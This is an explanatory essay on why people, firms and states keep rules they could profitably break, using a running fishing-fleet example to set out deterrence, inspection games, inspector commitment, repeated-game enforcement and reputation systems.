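# Whether agents keep rules they could profitably break, and how commitments are enforced

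## What compliance is and when breaking a rule pays

Compliance means acting as a rule requires, whatever the reason. A breach is an act that the rule forbids, whether or not anyone notices it. People, companies and governments often accept a rule and later find that they would do better by breaking it. Examples include a taxpayer with cash income, a member of a price cartel, a state that has signed an arms treaty, and an AI developer that has promised to hold back a powerful model. Many comply anyway. Economists, lawyers, political scientists and philosophers have tried to explain why, and much of their work starts from a simple model in which breaking the rule looks like the only sensible choice.

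### Two fleets and a closed ground

Suppose two fishing fleets work the same coast and have agreed to leave one fishing ground closed so the fish can recover. If both stay out, each earns 3 for the season. If both fish the ground, each earns 1. If only one fishes it, that fleet earns 5 and the other 0. In the table, the first fleet's earnings come first.

| | Second fleet complies | Second fleet fishes |
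|---|---|---|
| **First fleet complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First fleet fishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second fleet stays out, the first earns 5 by fishing and 3 by complying. If the second fleet fishes, the first earns 1 by fishing and nothing by complying. The gain from breach is how much more an agent earns by breaking the rule than by keeping it, before any penalty. Here it is 2 if the other fleet stays out and 1 if it fishes. The second fleet faces the same payoffs, so both fish, and each earns 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned if both had complied.

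Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so the fleets would face the same dilemma if the 5 were 50. The fleets don't have to be clever or predict each other's choices, because each only has to know its own earnings.

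Both fleets fishing is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A fleet that stopped fishing while the other continued would earn 0 instead of 1. Both fleets complying is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its earnings from 3 to 5 by fishing. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players, and here each fleet earns 1 when both could earn 3. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond, without an outside authority. If the fleets meet for only one season, an informal agreement to comply is not enough because it is not self-enforcing.

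Many rules are easier to keep than the closed-ground rule. For example, a driver gains nothing by being the only one on the wrong side of the road. Panther (1998), in *Non-Legal Sanctions*, uses the word "convention" only for rules like this, which hold even when nobody punishes a deviation. The closed ground is nearly the opposite, because the temptation to break the rule grows as others keep it. UC Santa Barbara's Bren School describes the same problem in real marine reserves, where the incentive to poach grows as the fish recover.

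### When there is a next season

Fleets that meet repeatedly can retaliate. Suppose the second fleet will respond to any breach by fishing the ground in every later season. The first fleet then gains 2 now and loses 2 in each season after that, since it earns 1 where it would have earned 3. Whether breach pays depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 2 next season counts as 1.8 today, the same loss a season later counts as 1.62, and all the future losses add up to 18, far more than the gain of 2. With a discount factor of 0.3, they add up to about 0.86, so breach pays.

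A low discount factor can reflect impatience, but Panther points out that it can also reflect the chance that one party leaves and the relationship ends. A patient owner who expects to sell the boats in the spring therefore has a low discount factor for this purpose. John Nash made the same connection early, in comments on a draft of Flood's report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated a game with a fixed chance of stopping after each round as equivalent to one in which later payoffs lose value at a fixed rate.

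### Who does the enforcing

In the repeated game, the injured fleet itself punishes the violation. This is one of several enforcement arrangements that Panther, following the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, classifies by who imposes the sanction.

An agent may enforce a rule on itself. A captain who has taken the rule to heart feels bad about poaching even when the catch is good, and policing is not a problem because the would-be poacher is also the enforcer. When the injured party enforces the rule, it usually does so by ending the cooperation. The parties can also arrange a sanction in advance. For example, each fleet might give the other something of its own that it values and would lose by cheating, which economists call a hostage. Injured parties do not always want to punish, because punishing can leave them worse off. The two fleets avoid this problem because the injured fleet can punish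 a breach just by going fishing, which it would choose to do in a single season anyway.

Outsiders can also enforce a rule, whether they are other captains who refuse to crew with a cheat or a state with a coastguard and courts. An outside authority usually works through the expected penalty, the probability of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. If the coastguard catches one breach in four and the fine is 12, the expected penalty is 3. That exceeds the gain from breach in either column of the table, so a fleet that cares only about its average earnings stays out. Compliance that comes from the prospect of a penalty or a response is called deterrence.

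North (1990), in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, makes similar distinctions. He also identifies a loss that would not appear in any list of breaches, because people do not make complicated bargains when they cannot be sure the other side will find it worthwhile to keep them.

### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

If the closed ground has no fish in it, both fleets will stay out every season and an inspector will report perfect compliance, even though the agreement has changed nothing.

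Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance from effectiveness. Compliance is a match between behavior and a rule, whatever the cause. Effectiveness is the degree to which the rule brings about desired changes in behavior. Either can occur without the other. When the Soviet economies collapsed, factories closed and pollution fell, so the successor states fully complied with environmental treaties that had not caused the drop. Conversely, Los Angeles failed for decades to meet federal air standards, yet its days above the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala accepts that other factors may have helped but thinks it is hard to deny that the law contributed.

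A third idea is depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define as the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They answer with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts equally few mistakes in each, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States likewise decide which treaties to negotiate and sign, so they may comply because they chose treaties that require little change.

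Deeper agreements tend to raise the gain from breach. In a model that Downs and colleagues built, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent, the threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to protect a cut of 5 percent. The largest cut the states could sustain was about 37 percent, and it required the threat of ending cooperation forever. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern counts against the optimists because it suggests that a good record on shallow agreements is poor evidence of how states would treat deep ones.

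Some scholars have dropped compliance as a measure altogether. Putnam (2019) considers this an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behavior. Her objection is reasonable, because it is useful to know whether someone kept a rule, provided that nobody mistakes this for a measure of what the rule achieved.

### The missing counterfactual

We can't directly observe what people would have done without a rule, so we can't directly measure what the rule achieved. Sometimes a government makes a rough estimate possible by changing the rule. Raustiala recounts that when Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, most residents drove much as before. But the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months, so the old limit had been holding back a small minority.

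The economist Jennifer Raynor and colleagues used ships' own position broadcasts and satellite radar to examine 1,380 marine protected areas that ban industrial fishing. In the 455 areas with the most frequent radar coverage, they found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometers, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*. This low density could reflect excellent compliance, but Sara Orofino, one of the researchers, said the team could not yet tell whether the bans kept vessels out or whether governments had placed the protected areas where few vessels wanted to go.

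Apparent compliance with fishing bans may partly reflect where protected areas are placed. Seguin and Mouillot report in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* that the absence of industrial fishing depended more on an area's location than on its level of protection. Areas free of fishing tended to be remote, unproductive or very close to shore. On the Great Barrier Reef, The Nature Conservancy's *Strictly Protected Marine Areas Can Effectively Deter Most Industrial Fishing* shows a section of the marine park where broadcasts and radar both indicate high compliance. Yet *Interactions between a Trawl Fishery and Spatial Closures for Biodiversity Conservation* found that closing more of the reef to trawlers in 2004 had only a small effect on the amount or pattern of trawling, because trawlers already hardly used most of the reef.

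Most African coastal states reserve a strip of water near the shore for small boats. *Deterring Industrial Vessels from African Coastal Fisheries* (Agarwal and Englander, 2025) estimates how many industrial vessels would fish there without the rule. Depth, temperature and the supply of fish change gradually across the edge of the strip, so a sudden jump in the number of industrial vessels at the line is probably caused by the rule. Such a jump appears in 6 of 20 countries. The jump exaggerates the rule's effect, however, because some vessels that would have fished inside the strip now crowd just outside it. Agarwal and Englander therefore estimated the excess outside the line and moved it back inside to reconstruct the pattern without the rule. On this estimate, the rule cut the number of industrial vessels inside the strip by an average of 46 percent in five of the six countries.

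Even where the rule worked, about half of the vessels still went in. An inspector would call that poor compliance, but it is better evidence that a rule works than the empty waters of a remote reserve. The six countries had stronger enforcement than the others, including more systematic patrols. This is consistent with deterrence, though countries with good patrols may differ from their neighbors in other ways.

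### Breaches that nobody sees

The other difficulty is that people who break rules tend to hide it. Suppose a patrol notices one breach in ten and records two in 100 nights. The official compliance rate is 98 percent, but poachers probably went out on about 20 nights, so the true rate is nearer 80 percent. Now suppose the state improves its monitoring (any activity that raises the chance of noticing a breach), and the patrol notices one breach in five. If poachers respond by going out half as often, the patrol again records two, and the official rate stays at 98 percent even though breaches have halved.

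One in ten is a realistic figure. In the protected areas that Raynor and colleagues studied, almost 90 percent of the fishing vessels that radar detected were missing from the broadcasts, according to UC Santa Barbara. Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, put the share of industrial fishing missing from public tracking at about three quarters worldwide. Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, detected industrial fishing in 47 percent of coastal protected areas, and two thirds of the vessels there were untracked. These figures don't measure how often vessels break the rules, because many protected areas allow fishing, and a vessel may be silent because the law does not require it to broadcast or because reception is poor. Radar also cannot detect boats shorter than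 15 meters.

Raustiala uses whaling as a standard case of a shallow rule: for most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at about the level the industry wanted, and recorded compliance was nearly perfect. But Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and that the Soviet Union left 178,726 of them out of its reports to the International Whaling Commission. In the Antarctic, it reported 2,710 humpbacks and took 48,721. A rule can therefore be shallow for one party and deep for another, since quotas that suited the industry as a whole evidently did not suit captains working to state production targets.

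The false reports also led to worse rules. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific were killing undersized female sperm whales and recording them as males. The Commission, believing that males were being hunted too heavily, lowered the minimum legal size, which encouraged whalers to take more of the females they had already depleted. Many delegates knew that the Soviet Union was cheating, though they probably didn't know how much.

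### Four reasons to comply

A fleet that stays out of a well-stocked fishing ground when it could profit by breaking the rule may have any of four reasons, or several at once.

An agent may keep a rule because it fears a penalty or expects others to respond to a breach. If one fleet breaks an agreement not to fish a ground, the other fleet may start fishing there too, and future partners may refuse to deal with a known cheat. An agent's reputation is what others believe about its future conduct, which affects how they deal with it. A breach can damage that reputation even if there is no fine.

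A fishing fleet may stay off a fishing ground because it has bound itself to do so. Before the season opens, an owner who doubts the crew's resolve, or wants to convince the other fleet that the crew will stay away, can sell the gear needed to fish there. A commitment device is an arrangement like this, made in advance so that a later breach brings a loss or is impossible.

Or the captain may stay out because that is the rule, a motive that experimenters try to isolate by asking people to follow unenforced rules that leave them worse off. Theorists disagree about how to describe this motive. Raustiala explains that, on the economic view, a law attaches a downside to certain acts and people weigh it against the benefits, so a captain would check the price of fish and the odds of meeting a patrol before deciding. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a rule is a reason for setting some other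 reasons aside, so a captain who follows the rule in this way would leave the price of fish out of the decision.

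## Models of penalties and inspection

Since the late 1960s, economists have assumed that offenders weigh what they could gain against the chance of being caught, as a fishing captain does when he compares the price of fish with the odds of meeting a patrol. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offense if its expected utility is greater than the utility they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to a person, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses.

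### Becker's condition

In the simplest case of Becker's model, a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about average earnings, complies when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. This is the same condition that kept a fleet out of the closed ground earlier.

Suppose a skipper can earn an extra 10 by fishing a closed ground for a night. If the coastguard catches him, he keeps the 10 but pays a fine of 50. He breaks even when the chance of getting caught is 10 divided by 50, or 20 percent, so he fishes the closed ground only if the chance is lower than that.

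The state can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by fining them more. A risk-neutral skipper is indifferent between the two, but patrols cost the state money. Becker cites an estimate that American authorities spent about $500 per reported offense on seven major felonies in 1965. A fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, since someone else receives what the offender pays. If all offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines. Catching one breach in a thousand would be enough if the fine were above 10,000. Becker thinks similar reasoning helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction.

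He asked how much enforcement is worth paying for. Because catching and punishing people is expensive, the best policy in his model usually leaves some offenses undeterred.

### Where the condition fails

The skipper can't pay more than he owns. Suppose he gains 10 from a breach, his boat and savings are worth 60, and the patrol catches one breach in ten. Deterring him would take a fine above 100, but a court can collect only 60, so the expected penalty is at most 6 even if the official fine is 1,000. To deter him with fines alone, the coastguard has to catch more than one breach in six, which is his gain divided by his wealth. A patrol that deters a rich owner may therefore fail to deter a poor one, or a rich one who has put each boat into a separate company with few assets. The state can threaten prison instead, but then it has to pay for guards and buildings, and nobody receives what the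 prisoner loses, whereas a fine goes to the state.

The skipper's choice also depends on his attitude to risk. Suppose he has 100, would gain 10 from a breach, and has a utility equal to the square root of his wealth, a common way of representing someone who dislikes risk. Compliance gives him a utility of 10. A 50 percent chance of a fine of 16 and a 10 percent chance of a fine of 80 both have an expected penalty of 8, so a risk-neutral skipper would breach in either case. This skipper's expected utility from breach is 10.09 with the small, frequent fine, so he breaches, and 9.99 with the large, rare one, so he complies. Someone who enjoys risk would respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the fine.

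Judges have long said that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and the early statistical studies that Becker cites usually found the same. He infers that offenders, on balance, like risk. But offenders' limited wealth would produce the same pattern. If a skipper would already lose everything he owns, doubling the fine adds nothing to the expected penalty, while doubling his chance of getting caught doubles it.

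Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence because they reduce the advantage of complying. If the coastguard fines 25 percent of skippers who breach and, by mistake, 10 percent of those who comply, a breach raises the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points. With a fine of 50, a breach adds an average of 7.5 in fines, less than the gain of 10. A fine of 70 would restore deterrence, but skippers who comply would then pay an average of 7 a night in mistaken fines. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on the mathematics of verification, observes that both sides of an inspection want to avoid false alarms.

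The people who impose penalties may also prefer not to impose them. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Suppose a skipper has a 25 percent chance of paying a fine of 50. If the state doubles the fine to 100 and courts respond by convicting half as many of the skippers the coastguard catches, that chance falls to 12.5 percent and the expected penalty stays at 12.5.

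### When the inspector also chooses

Becker's condition treats the skipper's chance of getting caught as a fixed number, like the chance of rain. But police who find that nobody is speeding have a reason to do something else, so the chance of getting caught depends on how people behave. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls ignoring this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as though he were alone until he found a footprint.

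Game theorists model this situation as an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. In a simple version, the skipper decides whether to fish the closed ground while the inspector decides whether to send out a patrol, and neither sees the other's choice first. The skipper still gains 10 from a breach and pays 50 if the inspector catches him. An inspection costs the inspector 1, and she gains 10 if she catches a breach. We assume for now that an inspection always detects a breach. The skipper's payoff comes first in the table.

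| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays in port |
|---|---|---|
| **Skipper breaches** | −40, 9 | 10, 0 |
| **Skipper complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell is a Nash equilibrium. If the inspector inspects, the skipper complies, but if he complies, she saves money by staying in port. If she stays in port, he breaches, and if he breaches, she inspects. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player chooses between the options with specific probabilities.

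To find the equilibrium probabilities, let *q* be the chance of an inspection. The skipper expects 10 − 50*q* from a breach and 0 from compliance, which are equal when *q* is 0.2. If *q* were lower, he would always breach, and the inspector would respond by inspecting every night. If it were higher, he would never breach, and she would stop inspecting. Now let *b* be the chance of a breach. The inspector expects 10*b* − 1 from an inspection and 0 from staying in port, which are equal when *b* is 0.1. In equilibrium, inspections happen on 20 percent of nights and breaches on 10 percent.

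Tsebelis points out that much the same frequencies can arise without anyone choosing at random, when many slightly different officers meet many slightly different members of the public and none of them knows exactly what the others want. The 10 percent can then be the share of skippers who breach on a given night.

### Why a larger fine may change nothing

Suppose the state doubles the fine to 100. The skipper now expects 10 − 100*q* from a breach, so inspections fall by half, to 10 percent of nights, the rate at which he is indifferent between breaching and complying. The fine doesn't appear in the inspector's calculation, so breaches still happen on 10 percent of nights.

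Tsebelis's main result is that a harsher penalty ends up reducing inspections rather than offenses. He accepts that offenses may fall at first, but the police then find less to catch and cut back, and offenses return to their old rate. Rewards for good behavior have the same effect in the model. If the state paid the skipper 5 for each night of compliance, inspections would again fall to 10 percent and breaches would stay at 10 percent. Tsebelis concludes that managers who raise rewards and penalties will monitor less without getting better conduct from their staff.

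Official records would again be misleading. The inspector would catch an average of one breach in 100 nights instead of two, but only because she inspects half as often. A minister could present the drop as proof that the larger fine had worked.

As indirect evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences in which the criminologist Daniel Nagin found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter. The review offers only modest support, because studies too poor to detect a real effect would have led to the same conclusion. Tsebelis himself also notes that legal systems may become stricter when crime rises, which would make penalties look less effective than they are.

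Within the model, the result also requires the fine to be larger than the gain from breach. If the fine were 8, the skipper would fish the closed ground every night and treat it as a license fee. Raising it from 8 to 50 would cut breaches from 100 percent of nights to 10 percent. Once the fine is large enough to deter him if he were sure to receive it, raising it further does not reduce breaches.

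### What the inspector gets out of it

Tsebelis's result follows from the assumption that the fine doesn't affect the inspector's payoffs. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector earns the fine when she catches someone. If the skippers' inspector kept the fine of 50 instead of getting 10 for each breach she caught, she would be willing to inspect as long as at least one skipper in 50 was breaching, so the equilibrium breach rate would be 2 percent. Doubling the fine would halve that rate to 1 percent. But if she didn't keep the fine, and a larger one led to long appeals that cut her reward for catching a breach from 10 to 5, the breach rate would rise from 10 to 20 percent.

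Tsebelis advises anyone who wants fewer breaches to change the inspector's payoffs. Cutting the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 would halve breaches to 5 percent. More accurate inspections also help. *Inspection and crime prevention* allows for inspections that miss some breaches. If the inspector in the table missed half of them, she would have to inspect on 40 percent of nights to keep the skipper indifferent, and he would breach on 20 percent, both twice the original rates. Better radar would therefore reduce both inspections and breaches, whereas a larger fine would reduce only inspections.

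### An inspector who commits in advance

The most important reply to Tsebelis is that the outcome changes if the inspector can commit to a policy before the skipper acts. Suppose she announces that she will inspect on 21 percent of nights, chosen at random, and can't go back on it. The skipper now expects to lose 0.5 from each breach, so he complies every night. Over 100 nights, the announcement raises the number of inspections from 20 to 21 and reduces the number of breaches from ten to zero.

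| Fine | Can the inspector commit? | Inspections per 100 nights | Breaches | Breaches caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | No | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | Yes | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Yes | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists call this inspector leadership. An inspector can announce how often she will check, while a skipper who plans to break the law can't announce it. Maschler analyzed this in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) gives a short proof. Strictly, the inspector only has to commit to a 20 percent inspection rate. The skipper is then indifferent between complying and breaking the law, but the only stable outcome is that he complies, because she could make compliance strictly better for him by inspecting slightly more often.

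Tsebelis had considered an inspector who moves first and thought that his result would still hold. If the police inspected more often than the equilibrium rate, he argued, the public would stop offending and the police would want to cut back. That is true only if the police can change their rate, which commitment prevents. He also extended the result to economic sanctions, where the target country moves first and the other country then decides whether to punish it. The extension fails for the payoffs in the table, because an inspector who could see a breach before deciding what to do would always respond to it, and the skipper would therefore comply.

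An inspector may not want to deter breaches. Von Stengel's proof assumes that she prefers compliance to breach at the announced rate, but the inspector in the table does not. She earns 10 from every catch and loses nothing when she misses one, so her best plan is to announce a rate just below 20 percent. The skipper would then breach every night, and she would earn nearly 1.8 a night on average, whereas she would lose 0.2 a night by deterring him. A town that funds its police with speeding fines has a similar incentive.

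Now suppose that every breach also costs the inspector 5, whether or not she catches it, because she is responsible for the fish stock. Without commitment, the equilibrium is still 20 percent inspections and 10 percent breaches, since the damage is the same whether she goes out or stays in port. Her average cost is then 0.5 a night. Committing to 21 percent inspections deters the skipper and costs her only 0.21. If the other numbers stay the same, she does better by committing whenever a breach costs her more than about 2.

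The commitment may be harder to keep than to make, because once the skipper complies, every patrol costs 1 and finds nothing, and a finance ministry may ask why it is paying for them. If the inspector cuts back on patrols and the skipper finds out, the original problem returns. Von Stengel imagines her using a roulette wheel or some other device whose odds outsiders can verify. A law that fixed the inspection rate might also work, if the legislature didn't change it as soon as the results looked good.

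A limited number of inspections creates a further problem, because the skipper can gain by waiting until they are used up. Suppose the inspector can pay for only one inspection over two nights, and the skipper can make one breach, worth 10 to him, and can see whether she came on the first night. If she did, he can safely breach on the second. If she didn't, he knows she will come on the second and doesn't breach. She should therefore inspect on the first night with a probability of one in six. His expected gain is then one sixth of 10, whether he waits or breaches on the first night.

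With that commitment, he complies on the first night. One time in six she uses up her inspection that night, and he then breaches on the second night without any risk. Von Stengel proves that, in general, the inspected party under such a commitment complies as long as any inspections remain and then breaks the rule whenever it is profitable.

### What the models leave out

These models assume that the skipper knows how often the inspector goes out, but real skippers have to guess from experience and gossip. If the coastguard doubles its patrols without telling anyone, the extra patrols deter nobody until skippers notice or hear about them. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) relaxes the assumption that offenders calculate perfectly. It models a single long-serving inspector who faces a changing population of would-be offenders with limited rationality, so the inspector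 has to plan how enforcement should change over time.

In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), Tsebelis and two critics debate the inspection game. William Bianco argued that the model should have the players meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook objected that it needs more than two players.

The number of players matters because offenders can lower one another's chance of being fined. Suppose a fleet has 100 boats, and a patrol that is always at sea can catch and fine up to ten of them a night. A boat that enters the closed ground alone is certain to be fined 50. If all 100 enter, each has only a 10 percent chance of a fine, so the expected penalty is 5. With a gain of 10 from fishing there, breaking the rule pays once more than 50 boats enter. The same fleet, with the same fine and patrol, could therefore settle into full compliance or none, depending on what each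 skipper expects the others to do.

Becker's model allows for conscience through a catch-all variable that covers everything other than the probability and size of the punishment, and he mentions that education might make people more law-abiding. But the model doesn't explain where that willingness to obey comes from. In the inspection game, conscience can reduce inspections without reducing breaches. If breaking the rule bothers every skipper as much as losing 3, the gain from breach is effectively 7. When the inspector can't commit, inspections fall to 14 percent of nights and breaches stay at 10 percent.

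This changes if some skippers care much more than others. *Inspector Leadership* notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Suppose 95 percent of skippers would never fish the closed ground, whatever it paid. Even if the other 5 percent fished there every night, inspecting a randomly chosen boat would bring the inspector an average of 0.5 and cost her 1, so she would stay in port. Compliance would be 95 percent without any patrols, whether the fine were 50 or 5,000.

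## Models of repeated dealings and reputation

Two fleets that share a coast year after year may not need a coastguard or a court to enforce their rules, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other breaks them. That threat kept the first fleet out of the closed ground when its discount factor was 0.9 but not when it was 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5.

### How patient the fleets have to be

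A fleet that always complies earns 3 a season. If it breaches, it earns 5 that season and 1 in every later one, because the other fleet responds by fishing the ground for good. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor. Earning 1 in every season from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, so compliance is worth 3/(1 − δ) and breach is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the fleet complies if

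3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives the general condition that the gain from breach must be no more than δ/(1 − δ) times what the agent loses in each later period when cooperation ends. This condition doesn't depend on the number of players, so a hundred fleets that could all see one another would need no more patience than two. A larger gain from poaching would require more patience. If poaching brought in 41 instead of 5, the fleets would need a discount factor δ of at least 0.95.

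A milder threat deters a breach only if the fleets are more patient. Suppose the second fleet fishes the ground for one season after a breach and then forgives. The first fleet gains 2 now and loses 2 next season, which is worth less than 2 today, so it always gains by breaching. Two seasons of retaliation are enough to deter it if the discount factor is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.54.

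### When a breach goes unnoticed

Suppose the fleets learn about each other's fishing only from official catch figures, which come out so late that a poacher earns 5 a season for three seasons before the other fleet responds. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so the fleets need a discount factor of at least about 0.79.

| Seasons of poaching before the response | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
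| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A fleet that discounts the future only because of a 5 percent interest rate has a discount factor of 0.95, and would comply even if poaching went unnoticed for 14 seasons. Slow detection weakens the agreement more when the fleets may stop dealing with each other. If there is a one-in-five chance each season that a fleet will leave the coast, the discount factor falls to 0.76, and the agreement holds if detection takes two seasons but not if it takes three.

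Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thinks slow retaliation probably explains why the United States broke world trade rules by imposing steel tariffs in 2002. The European Union could not respond until two World Trade Organization panels had ruled. It then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to start in December 2003. This threat led President Bush to lift the steel tariffs shortly before that date, but by then American steelmakers had had more than a year of protection.

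*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate when information arrives after random delays, as long as they wait before acting on it.

### When bad luck looks like cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold too much, or that customers are buying less. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the members compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to cooperating.

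The fleets could do something similar. Suppose a yearly survey finds few fish in the closed ground 10 percent of the time if both fleets have complied, and 60 percent of the time if one has poached. After a poor survey, both fleets fish the ground for a set number of seasons. With a discount factor of 0.9, this punishment must last at least four seasons to deter poaching. Nobody poaches, but a poor survey still occurs once in every ten seasons of compliance, on average. The fleets therefore spend about four seasons out of 14 in punishment, and their average earnings fall from 3 to about 2.4. They have to carry out the punishment even though both know that neither cheated, because if they waived it, poaching would go unpunished too.

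Price wars are therefore poor evidence of cheating. Anyone measuring how long real cartels last has to decide whether a price war marks the end of a cartel or is part of how it works.

A shared signal is almost useless in a large group. If 50 fleets rely on one survey, a single poacher barely changes the chance of a poor result, so the threat of punishment gives each fleet almost no reason to comply. Wolitzky mentions producers who all face one market price and polluters who share a water source. A large group needs information about individual members, and the amount it needs grows roughly in proportion to its size.

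### Punishment by strangers

If a merchant is cheated by someone he will never deal with again, only the cheat's later partners can retaliate. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) describes a rule for such retaliation. The cheat must behave honestly while his next partner cheats him once, and he then returns to good standing. A merchant who fails to punish a cheat becomes liable to the same punishment. With the fishing payoffs, someone who breaches gains 2 now but earns 0 instead of 3 next time, so the rule works if the discount factor is at least two thirds.

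Merchants can follow this rule only if they know who has cheated. When they know nothing about a new partner's past and never meet the same partner twice, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat. Telling everyone about every deal would be expensive. Milgrom and colleagues found a cheaper alternative in the private judges who settled merchants' disputes in medieval Europe under customs known as the law merchant.

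In their model, each trader pays the judge before a deal to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If one of them cheats, the other can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge awards damages. The judge can't force anyone to pay, but he records unpaid judgments, and nobody will trade honestly with a trader who has one. He hears complaints only from traders who checked the records first, which gives everyone a reason to check.

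The damages must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable and cover the victim's cost of complaining, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than stop trading. Suppose an honest deal earns 1, cheating earns 7 and a check costs one third. An honest deal then earns two thirds after the check, and with a discount factor of 0.9, future honest trade is worth 9 times that, or 6. The gain from cheating is also 6, so a judgment that costs the cheat 6 is just enough. It works even if half is lost in the transfer and the victim spends the other 3 on the complaint.

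Milgrom and colleagues' model shows that a judge without police could enforce contracts, but the history is disputed. The Champagne fairs, which were central to European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, partly inspired the model. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there. If they are right, the fairs are an example of enforcement by courts, and the case for private judges needs other evidence.

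*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) examines how communities can punish cheats who keep changing partners. Under one rule, anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone else. The number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first, so the cheating soon spreads back to the person who started it. A patient trader therefore stays honest, even if all the traders are anonymous. But Kandori warned, in a passage that Sugaya and Wolitzky quote, that the rule punishes innocent people and that a few mistakes can destroy cooperation throughout the community.

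People who always cheat undermine cooperation even more than mistakes do. If each trader has a small, independent chance of being one, a large population will contain several, and one more barely changes how everyone else behaves. An ordinary trader can therefore start cheating without making her own future noticeably worse. Wolitzky reports that cooperation then almost disappears in a large enough anonymous population, however patient the other traders are.

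Communities can solve this problem by keeping track of individuals. Kandori proved that they can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates it systematically. Gossip and online ratings can serve the same purpose, although both depend on people telling the truth. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often responded to a bad rating by giving the buyer one, which gave buyers a reason not to report bad experiences. eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings in 2008. Cheats can also return under a new name, so newcomers may have to accept worse terms until they build a record.

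### Excuses and rigid rules

Keeping track of individuals is harder when some breaches have a good excuse. Suppose skippers may fish the closed ground if they would otherwise be unable to pay their crews. Skippers who only claim to be in trouble will then fish there too. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that societies adopt rules without exceptions to prevent such false excuses.

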